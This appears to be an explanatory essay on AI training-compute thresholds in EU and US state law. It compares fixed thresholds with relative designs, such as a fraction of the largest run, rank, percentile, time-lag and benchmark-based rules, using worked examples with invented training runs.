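# AI compute thresholds set relative to the largest training run

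## Training compute and why the reach of a fixed threshold changes

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or policy, above which certain duties apply to an AI model. The thresholds now in European Union and United States law are fixed numbers. For example, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations has to publish how it manages the risks, test the model, or notify an authority. A fixed threshold changes only when someone amends it, whereas a relative threshold would change automatically because it would be based on other training runs, for instance one tenth of the largest run to date. The case for a relative threshold depends on how the reach of a fixed one changes as the technology does.

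### What the number counts

These models are large sets of numerical values, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it works through the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the computer performs to do this, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at that rate comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

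GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of training runs. Ten thousand A100 chips running at their rated speed would take ten and a half weeks to do that much computation. In practice they would take longer, because chips in a large cluster run below their rated speed. GPT-3, from May 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. People in the field state such gaps in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half an order is a factor of about 3.2. GPT-4 took about 67 times the compute of GPT-3, a little under two orders of magnitude more.

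There is no agreed method for counting training compute, and the main dispute is whether to include the work that follows pre-training, the long first run on general data. After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on narrower material and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the better attempts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. Downstream firms may also fine-tune one model many times, and each version would need a fresh count. The European and American rules described below, however, include the later stages. The argument that these stages are small is also weaker now, because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did when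 Heim and Koessler wrote.

### Why regulators start with compute

A regulator who wants precautions in place during training, such as protection of the model's files against theft, needs a measure that is available before the model exists. Large runs are so expensive that developers plan them closely, and they can estimate the training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. They cannot test what the model can do until it exists.

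Training compute is also a single number that is easy to obtain. A company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design or data. A developer cannot easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, because at any given state of the art that produces a weaker model. A threshold based on a benchmark would be easier to avoid, since a developer can tune a model to do well or badly on a particular test.

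Training compute is a useful measure because it is linked to capability, but this link is looser than the other two properties. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting data falls smoothly as training compute rises, in regular patterns known as scaling laws. The model's practical abilities also improve, but unevenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, gives the example of the early GPT-3 models, whose arithmetic scores were near zero at small scale and then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, though for many tasks an almost correct answer is of no use. Danger is linked to compute even more loosely, because it also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

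Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a very crude proxy for risk. In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker had questioned whether it was a proxy worth using and warned that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that the threshold should serve as an initial filter, picking out the few models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then determine which safeguards those models need. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess systemic risks, even though reaching that number doesn't itself make a platform dangerous.

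Training runs that use more compute also cost more. At a 2024 rental price that Heim and Koessler describe as optimistic, the computing for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for a run of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high enough threshold therefore does not affect universities and small firms.

### The fixed thresholds in law

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk.

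The American figure is 10^26, ten times higher. It first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office, and three states have since written it into statute:

- **California** enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025; the AI-law database AGORA holds it as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).
- **New York** passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and revised it through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a client note from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
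- **Illinois** followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, though the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly independent audits begin in 2028.

All three states count the original run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. They also use a revenue test. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 must publish a basic report on it and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, chiefly a public framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's legislators raised this figure from $100 million in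 response to objections, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. New York first defined large developers by compute and then adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU's definition has no revenue condition. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would also use 10^26, but it was still a bill in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

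### The largest runs grow

The frontier, taken here as the models with the most training compute, has moved up at a fairly steady rate for more than a decade. Epoch AI puts the growth at 4 to 5 times a year. The estimate depends on which models one includes:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
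| Ten largest, after the slowdown around 2018 | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The third row leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3 times a year. As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 to March 2023. Growth of 4 times a year gives 10^25 FLOP and growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10^25, and the estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two. The data stop in May 2024, so they don't establish the present rate, and training costs and chip supply could both slow growth, but the data remain a reasonable baseline.

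The compute used in the largest training run grows 4 to 5 times a year, so it increases tenfold in 17 to 20 months. That is the gap between the European threshold of 10^25 operations and the American threshold of 10^26. GPT-4 was among the largest models in 2023, at twice the European threshold. Once the largest run reaches 10^26, the European threshold covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, and a year and a half later, every model trained with at least a hundredth. The computation that a dollar buys on AI chips has also doubled about every 2.1 years, according to figures that Heim and Koessler cite, so a run that cost $70 million costs about half as much two years later, and the rule reaches developers with less money. A legal briefing carried by Mondaq in 2026 counted only a handful of models above 10^26 but cited projections of more than 200 by 2030.

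### Smaller runs do more

Meanwhile, better training methods, better use of data and new model designs raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research equating these gains to a doubling of the compute budget every nine months, or growth of about 2.5 times a year. Anson Ho and colleagues found that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year.

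Later estimates are higher and far less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in 2025, compared the compute behind models of similar ability released at different dates. It estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls between twofold and four-hundredfold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and described its method as quite unreliable. The older estimate of threefold is lower partly because it covers only pre-training, whereas comparisons of finished models include the gains from everything developers do afterwards. These comparisons also include the advantage of catching up, since a developer trying to match an existing model knows it can be done and can often train on the stronger model's output. Benchmarks also somewhat overstate newer models' ability, because developers train towards tests that did not exist when the older models came out.

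For a fixed threshold, the important rate is how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model falls, because it determines how soon a model trained below the threshold can do what once required a run above it. A threefold fall per year is probably too low an estimate, and tenfold is a guess that could be well off in either direction.

By public estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is about a fifth of what GPT-4 took and well under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On Artificial Analysis's composite benchmark index, as it stood that autumn, the DeepSeek model scored about 66 and GPT-4 about 21. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the index favours recent kinds of task and the newer model uses more computation to work out each answer. GPT-4 is still clearly the weaker model,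 yet it is the only one of the two above the threshold.

Researchers sometimes account for efficiency gains by using effective compute, the amount that an earlier year's methods would have needed for the same result. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP today matches what a 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP run would have produced three years ago. If it grows tenfold each year, the model matches a 10^28 FLOP run from then. Fine-tuning and similar enhancements after training add to this. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can be worth 5 to 20 times the original compute, for a small fraction of the cost.

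The two trends require opposite adjustments to the threshold. Legislators have to lower it every year to keep covering models of the same ability, but raise it to keep covering only the same few developers. Heim and Koessler see reasons for both, and add that regulators should raise the threshold if models just above it turn out to pose little risk.

### Duties above the line, or a ban

How much harm a badly placed threshold does depends on what happens to a developer who crosses it. The thresholds in the EU and the three states are triggers, which impose duties on the developer but let training continue. A ceiling is a limit that no run may exceed. A trigger set too low subjects a harmless model to some unnecessary reports and tests, whereas a ceiling set too low prevents the model from being built, so no later evaluation of it can correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler argue on similar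 grounds that crude measures should be paired with less burdensome and less final requirements, and that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. An argument that justifies a rough number as a trigger may therefore not justify it as a ceiling.

Existing law relies on officials and legislators to update compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its thresholds when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary, and the Commission can do so by delegated act, without a new statute. In California, only the Legislature can change the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update the law's definitions, considering among other things whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. An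 earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

To update a fixed threshold, someone has to notice that it no longer covers the intended set of models, choose a new number and get the change adopted, while the largest training run grows tenfold in under two years. This raises the question of whether the threshold should rise automatically with the largest run.

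## What a relative threshold has to specify

A relative threshold needs a formula. Under the simplest one, the rule covers a run if its training compute is at least M(t)/k, where M(t) is the training compute of the largest run completed by date t, and k, the distance factor, is a number the drafter chooses. If the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and k is 10, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. When someone completes a larger run, the threshold rises in the same proportion.

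Some proposals for a moving compute threshold don't include a formula for updating it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose a "dynamic" threshold above which cloud companies would check the identity of customers renting computing power. It would start at the compute used for models like GPT-4, and government and industry would review it regularly, so officials would still choose each new number. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold that should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems, but several different formulas could meet that goal. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes frontier training runs as record-breaking or near-record in compute. This definition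 is relative, but nobody can apply it to a particular run until someone decides how close to the record counts as near.

Heim and Koessler write that a regulator could set the threshold at the level of the highest-compute model at any given time, or one order of magnitude below it. These options correspond to k = 1 and k = 10 in the formula.

### One list of runs

Seven invented runs are enough to show what each drafting choice does. The frontier here again means the runs with the most training compute.

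| Run | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 |
| B | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| C | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| D | 6 × 10^25 |
| E | 4 × 10^25 |
| F | 2 × 10^25 |
| G | 8 × 10^24 |

With k = 10, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the rule covers A, B, C and D. Then a developer completes an eighth run, H, with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times as much as A. The frontier usually takes 13 to 16 months to grow that much. The threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and the rule now covers only H and A. B, C and D drop out, although nothing about them has changed. B's compute was five times the threshold before H and is one-sixth below it afterward.

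The table compares this with other rules. The factors 3.2 and 32 are half an order and one and a half orders of magnitude.

| Rule | Threshold before H | Covered before H | Threshold after H | Covered after H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, k = 10 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 (A–D) | 3 × 10^26 | 2 (H, A) |
| Largest run, k = 3.2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2 (A, B) | 9.5 × 10^26 | 1 (H) |
| Largest run, k = 32 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6 (A–F) | 9.5 × 10^25 | 4 (H, A–C) |
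| Second-largest run, k = 10 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5 (A–E) | 5 × 10^25 | 5 (H, A–D) |
| Three largest runs | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 (A–C) | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 (H, A, B) |
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 3 (A–C) | 10^26 | 4 (H, A–C) |

When H arrives, the fixed threshold covers one more run, while every rule that measures from the largest run covers fewer.

### The reference run

The largest run is an unstable reference point, because a single unusual project can shift it a long way. Measuring from the second-largest run avoids most of this. The threshold then rises from 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP when H is added, and the rule still covers five runs, with H replacing E. The size of H no longer matters, so it would have had the same effect at 3 × 10^28 FLOP. One developer would also find it harder to move such a threshold on purpose.

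The median of the top three is the second-largest run, so a median smooths more than the second-largest run does only if it includes more runs. The median of the top five is the third-largest run, and with k = 10 a threshold based on it covers six runs both before and after H. An average smooths much less. The average of the top three rises from 2.9 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^27, because H alone makes up four-fifths of the new total. The number of covered runs falls from five to three, and C misses the threshold by 4 per cent.

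A rule that uses the second-largest run also has to specify how to treat companies that train several large models. If one company trained both H and A, it alone would set the threshold. The drafter can prevent this by counting only each company's largest run. B would then be the reference, the threshold would return to 2.5 × 10^25, and the rule would cover six runs.

A drafter could instead set the threshold at the largest run that evaluators have already found to be safe. If they have cleared C, the rule covers every larger run, including A and B, and later H. The threshold then rises only when evaluators clear a larger model, however much compute other developers use. This ties the threshold more closely to risk, but somebody has to judge each model, so the threshold no longer moves automatically. It also assumes that a smaller model is no more dangerous than a larger one that passed,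 and better training methods make that assumption less reliable each year.

As defined above, M(t) can never fall, because a later, smaller run does not change the record. This becomes a problem if H is a one-off. Suppose that nobody else trains a model with more than 10^27 FLOP over the next two years. The threshold stays at 3 × 10^26, and the rule does not cover runs that are among the largest of their year. With a rolling window, in which the reference is the largest run of the past 24 months, H would drop out after 24 months and the threshold would fall to 10^26. But some developers would then face duties for models they had trained, and perhaps released, when the rule did not apply to them.

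Corrections raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the first figure for H is an outside estimate and H's developer later shows that the true total was 1.5 × 10^27, the threshold should have been 1.5 × 10^26, and B, at 2.5 × 10^26, was wrongly exempt. The drafter has to choose between applying the correction retroactively, which is accurate, and applying it only from then on, which lets developers rely on the number they were given.

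### The distance factor

Heim and Koessler sort models into three tiers that correspond roughly to values of k, where the threshold is 1/k of the largest training run. With k = 1, the rule covers only runs that match or exceed the record, which are the most likely to produce new dangerous capabilities. With k = 10, it also covers models at the current frontier. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought these models might already show warning signs of some dangerous capabilities, and that governments might want to check developers' assurances to the contrary. With k = 100, the rule also covers models below the frontier. This leaves a wide margin of safety, but companies and the regulator would spend effort on models that mostly turn out to be harmless.

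Heim and Koessler also suggest that regulators could add a buffer of about an order of magnitude, because a model may become more capable without more pre-training compute as fine-tuning and similar techniques improve. A drafter who thinks k = 10 is right for present techniques would then write k = 100.

The factor k also determines roughly how long a record-setting run stays covered. With the compute of the largest run growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, the threshold passes a former record after about 9 to 10 months if k is 3.2, 17 to 20 months if k is 10, and 26 to 30 months if k is 32. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses the same three values (0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude) to forecast how many models a relative threshold would cover.

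No calculation produces the right value of k. Choosing it is as much a matter of judgment as choosing 10^25 or 10^26, although k doesn't go out of date simply because training runs grow. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that regulators should be able to revise even an automatic threshold as they learn which models are risky.

### Which runs count

The rule has to specify which runs can set the reference and which runs are subject to duties. The two groups can differ, and these choices matter most for models that are unreleased, foreign or built for narrow tasks.

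Suppose the developer of H keeps it for internal use. If an unreleased run can set the reference, the threshold is 3 × 10^26 and the rule covers H and A. If only released runs can set it, the threshold stays at 5 × 10^25 and the rule covers H, A, B, C and D. A drafter who wants broad coverage would therefore leave unreleased runs out of the reference but still impose duties on them. Kumar and Manning count only released models, which is a reasonable simplification in a forecast, but a law that limited its duties in the same way would exempt any model used only internally, however large.

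If a company outside the regulator's jurisdiction trained H, a worldwide reference would put the threshold at 3 × 10^26 and leave A as the only covered domestic run. A domestic reference would keep all four covered. The worldwide reference makes sense if the regulator wants to supervise work near the state of the art wherever it happens. If the regulator wants to monitor its own leading developers, a worldwide reference has the odd result that a larger foreign training run can release them from their duties.

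The Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used so much compute for their time that including them in the trend makes later growth look slower. If a relative threshold had existed then, and any kind of system could have been the reference, these two narrow models would have raised the threshold for language models. Restricting the reference to general-purpose models solves this problem, provided that the law defines "general-purpose" clearly enough for developers to know in advance whether a model qualifies.

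Specialised biology tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest general-purpose run (k = 10) would never reach them. President Biden's executive order set a separate fixed threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold. A separate relative threshold with k = 10, measured from that model, would be 6 × 10^22, lower than the fixed one. Heim and Koessler are unsure that compute thresholds suit biology at all, because scaling laws are less firmly established there and many more organisations can afford runs of that size.

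Whatever compute the rule includes, it has to count the reference run and the other runs in the same way. Suppose that the figures on the list cover only pre-training, and that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 30 per cent to every run. Run E then totals 5.2 × 10^25. If the regulator still takes the reference from an estimate of A's pre-training compute, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and the rule covers E. If the regulator counts A's later stages too, the threshold is 6.5 × 10^25 and E is well below it. E's developer therefore needs to know how someone else counted A's compute as well as its own total, which is all it would need under a fixed threshold.

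### When the threshold moves

If M(t) changes on the day someone completes a record run, a developer can start training under one threshold and finish under another. The developer can't know its duties at the start, because they depend on work that other companies may be keeping secret. Kumar and Manning sketch a simple solution in which the regulator fixes the reference at the start of each three-month period. Throughout that period, the rule covers any run that uses at least a tenth of the reference compute.

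In the example, the quarter begins on 1 January with A as the reference, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP until 31 March. A developer that plans a run of 10^26 FLOP in January knows that the rule will cover it. H finishes in mid-February. The rule covers H because it is above the reference, but the threshold stays the same for everyone else until 1 April, when the regulator makes H the new reference and the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP that starts in April is exempt.

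Fixing the reference for each period gives developers certainty, but the reference goes slightly out of date before the next update. If the largest run grows 4 to 5 times a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 in three months, so by the end of an average quarter a nominal k of 10 works like a k of 14 or 15. With yearly updates, it would work like a k of 40 or 50 by December. The rule would then cover more runs than the drafter intended, and many of them would drop out at once when the reference is updated in January. Shorter periods reduce the drift but give developers less notice.

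A nine-month training run spans at least three quarterly periods, so the drafter has to say which one counts. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and it projects that they will reach about nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. It estimates that longer runs stop making economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods.

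The start date makes sense if developers are to know their status in advance. But during a nine-month run, the compute of the largest completed run grows by a factor of about three. A model that just met a threshold of one-tenth of the reference compute at the start therefore has about a thirtieth of it when training ends. Applying the threshold at completion would give a more accurate comparison, but it would bring back the uncertainty that the quarterly rule removes. Waiting until completion would also be too late if the duties include protecting the model's files during training.

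The drafter must then decide whether a covered model stays covered when the threshold rises. B, C and D dropped out when H arrived only because every run in the example was tested again. If the regulator tests each run once, when training begins, those three models stay covered for as long as their developers use them, and the total number of covered models grows even as the threshold rises. Repeated testing keeps the list short, but it can end a duty to report incidents while thousands of people are still using the model. A law could test once for some duties and repeatedly for others.

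Cloud providers would also need to know the threshold if the law asked them to report large customers. Egan and Heim point out that providers can track a customer's total compute because they charge for chips by the hour. Contracts often state the amount of compute in advance, but some customers buy more as they go. Egan and Heim would therefore have providers monitor usage continuously and run their checks before a customer reaches the threshold. A threshold fixed for a whole quarter is easier to build into these checks than one that could change on any day.

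### Rank and percentile

A rank rule covers the N largest runs. With N = 3, it covers A, B and C before H is trained, and H, A and B afterwards. The count is always three, so a regulator can easily plan its staffing. However, the rule has no distance factor, so it doesn't account for how much the runs differ in size. If H were 100 times as large as A, the rule would still cover A and B. If ten developers trained almost identical models, it would cover only three of them.

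Epoch AI's research on training time uses a rank rule, counting a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when its developer published it. A model's status under this rule is fixed at publication. With N = 3, the number of runs the rule covers on the invented list depends on the order in which developers finished them. It covers all seven if they finished from smallest to largest, because each run was the largest so far when it appeared, but only A, B and C if they finished from largest to smallest. A law that says "the three largest models" without a date could mean either the models that ranked in the top three when they were published or a list that changes with each new run.

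In 2024, Sara Hooker questioned whether compute was a useful proxy for risk and proposed a percentile threshold instead of a fixed one. Auditors would focus on the top 5 to 10 per cent of models reported each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures, such as benchmarks for the particular risks that worry policymakers. She argued that fixed thresholds work for measures like birth weight, which are stable and have most cases near the average. They suit training compute poorly because a few models use vastly more than the rest, and the whole distribution shifts from year to year. A percentile would also let regulators rank similar models against each other, for instance by comparing biological models only with other biological models. The new government safety institutes would have a predictable number of models to examine each year, which would help them build expertise.

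That last benefit depends on how many models are in the ranking. Ten per cent of the seven invented runs is less than one run, so after rounding up, the rule covers only A, or only H once H appears. If the year's reports contain 100 models, these seven and 93 smaller ones, the rule covers five to ten models at 5 to 10 per cent, and ten would include all seven and three of the smaller ones. If the reports contain 200 models, the rule covers ten to twenty. Because a percentile fixes only the share of models covered, the number covered depends on how many small models developers report. The drafter therefore has to define the population at least as carefully as the percentage.

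Hooker supports her case with thresholds that governments already adjust automatically. The United States raises the limit for exempting consumer loans from certain rules in line with a price index. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 per cent of the national median. These are good precedents for automatic adjustment, but the poverty line works more like M(t)/k than like a percentile because it is a fixed fraction of a reference value. The share of people below it can rise or fall, whereas a percentile would classify the same share as poor every year. The poverty line also uses a median, which one very rich person hardly affects, while M(t) depends entirely on the largest run.

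### Months and benchmark scores

Distance from the frontier can also be measured in time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, judged on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of leading AI companies, similarly counts general-purpose models and systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. Both definitions define the frontier by capability, regardless of compute. The Forum's definition also gives broad coverage because unreleased models can count as frontier, but models only have to outperform widely deployed ones.

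The same idea works with compute. The rule would cover every run at least as large as the largest one that existed 12 months earlier. Suppose B was the record a year ago and A finished six months ago. The threshold is 2.5 × 10^26, and the rule covers A and B. When H finishes, the threshold does not move, so the rule covers H, A and B. Six months later, A is a year old, the threshold becomes 5 × 10^26, and B drops out. Six months after that, H raises the threshold to 3 × 10^27, and A drops out too.

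While the largest run grows steadily by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, this rule is equivalent to setting k at 4 to 5. It lets developers know the next year's thresholds in advance, because the runs that will set them have already finished. It works badly when growth is uneven. A year after a leap like H, it covers no run smaller than the record, even if every other developer is still far behind.

A threshold based on benchmark scores would cover any model within, say, ten points of the best. If runs A to G hypothetically score 70, 66, 63, 55, 61, 50 and 58, the rule covers A, B, C and E. D is exempt even though it used 50% more compute than E, because E's developer had better methods. If H then scores 78, the rule covers only H and A.

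This measure is closer to what regulators care about, since it catches efficient small models that a compute threshold misses. But a ten-point gap does not always mean the same thing. On a test with a maximum of 100, once the leading models score above 90, all are within ten points of the best and the rule no longer separates them. Researchers also disagree about which tests to use. Heim and Koessler name three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone and note that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score considerably. Using a broad set of benchmarks, as in the definition from *Frontier AI Auditing*, reduces the dependence on any one test but does not remove it.

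The more basic obstacle is that a developer cannot test a model before it exists, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of a model's abilities highly unreliable because forecasters disagree so much. These limits are acceptable for an audit of a company whose models are already in use, but not for a duty that begins before training.

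## Relative definitions in laws and policy proposals

The laws in force in the EU and three US states use fixed compute thresholds, not a formula like M(t)/k. But several legal texts and proposals define the models they cover by comparison with other models, usually by capability rather than compute. They differ in which models serve as the reference, who makes the comparison, and whether the reference changes as better models appear. Of these, only the EU's AI Act now binds developers, and it combines a relative definition with a fixed compute threshold.

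### The most advanced models in EU law

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced" models. The legal test is therefore relative to other models. The 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51(2) only creates a presumption that a model meets this test, and Article 52(2) lets the developer rebut it.

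The definition omits most of what a relative threshold has to specify: the number of models that count as the most advanced, the benchmarks that measure them, and a distance factor. Read literally, "match or exceed" covers only models at least as capable as the leaders, which is roughly k = 1 with capability in place of compute. The presumption covers models much further behind. Six of the seven hypothetical runs in the previous section exceed 10^25 FLOP, including F, which used one twenty-fifth of A's compute. Once H is trained, F has less than a hundredth of the largest run's compute, but the Act still presumes that F is among the most advanced.

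The gap between the two tests depends on whether "the most advanced" means the best current models or the best models when the Act was written. Heim and Koessler argue that it means the best current models, because legislators who meant the frontier on a particular date, such as the day the Act entered into force, would have named that date for legal certainty. On this interpretation, the Commission has to raise the 10^25 figure as the frontier rises.

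The fixed reading has some support. "Recorded" could mean recorded by the time legislators adopted the definition. *Recital 111*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, also ties the compute figure to the state of the art "at the time of entry into force", which was August 2024. High-impact capabilities would then be those of the best models of that summer, and any later model that reached the same level would have them, even if it were far behind the best models of its own time. But the recital attaches the date only to the amount of compute. Its earlier definition of high-impact capabilities has no date, which suggests the drafters left it out deliberately and supports Heim and Koessler's argument.

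Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art" when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, but does not specify whether to raise or lower them. The number should fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to track a fixed level of capability, but should generally rise if it is meant to track the current frontier. Heim and Koessler suspect that the article mentions hardware because of a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips change who can afford a run of a given size but not what the run produces. They also criticise the article for omitting two factors they consider crucial, namely better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope with them.

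The European Commission interprets the high-impact level as one that changes over time. Its Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes the covered models as the most advanced "at that point in time" and adds that the list may change. It also says the Commission could adjust the existing threshold and introduce others. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says more explicitly that the level is not fixed and that it expects the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve".

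These guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, so its interpretation will apply in practice unless the Court rejects it. The Commission has not yet acted on that interpretation by changing the threshold. The version of Article 51 that it publishes, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25, although the largest training runs had passed 10^26 well over a year earlier.

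### How the EU comparison works in practice

When a developer notifies the European Commission that a model has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP, it can argue that the model should not be classed as posing systemic risk. According to the Commission, it can claim either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. Safeguards do not count towards the second argument, so a model that is safe only because its developer has restricted it stays in the class. The developer can use the same safeguards to meet the duties that apply to that class.

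The first argument relies on the relative definition. The developer submits benchmark results or, if the model isn't finished, forecasts of them, for example from scaling laws. The Commission strongly advises it to add the model's design, parameter count, training data and methods. Officials then assess whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. They also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a developer whose run used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP starts with a stronger case than one whose run used 10^26. The burden of proof lies with the developer, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

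The duties apply to a developer seeking an exemption from the moment its model meets the condition until the Commission informs the developer that it has accepted the case. If the facts behind that decision later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life, so a developer that wins an exemption and then greatly improves the model may have to notify the Commission and argue its case again.

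The EU comparison is therefore a test applied once. Because notification can come before training begins, the Commission may be comparing a forecast for an unfinished model with the best models of that day, and stronger competitors could appear before training ends. If the model was among the leaders at notification, the developer has no later opportunity under this procedure to argue that others have overtaken it. The guidelines provide for reassessment only where the Commission itself designated the model on the basis of its capabilities or impact. The developer can then ask again after six months, with "objective, detailed and new reasons". Advances at the frontier therefore affect which new models are classified, but do not by themselves remove the classification from earlier ones.

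The relative definition currently has little effect on models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A small, efficient model that matches the best ones legally has high-impact capabilities. But until the Commission specifies benchmarks for judging this, only compute can trigger the duty to notify, through either the 10^25 threshold or the separate rule for firms that modify someone else's model. A developer could therefore have a covered model without any clear sign of it. To fill the gap, the Commission can itself designate such a model, based on criteria that include parameters, data, capabilities and number of users.

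An advantage of this arrangement over M(t)/k is that developers know from a fixed number when they have to notify, and the uncertain comparison comes in mainly when they ask for an exemption. They can also argue for an exemption using benchmark scores, which are usually public for released models, without knowing their competitors' training compute, which many companies don't disclose.

### "Today's" models and the models of 2024

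The UK used nearly the same words as the EU when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In a discussion paper for the summit, it gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples and added that future frontier systems might not be language models.

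This definition only set the agenda for a two-day summit, so nobody had to apply it to a particular model. A law meant to stay in force for years would have to specify which date "today's" refers to. If it means the date of the summit, the reference level stays fixed at late 2023, and models that are now small and cheap would count as frontier AI. If it means the date on which someone applies the definition, the reference level moves over time, as it does on the Commission's reading of the AI Act.

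Earlier that year, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data for many uses) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. An appendix on turning this into a legal definition used a fixed figure of 10^26 FLOP as an example. The paper's definition doesn't compare models with one another, so a model that falls behind its competitors is still a frontier model as long as it could be dangerous.

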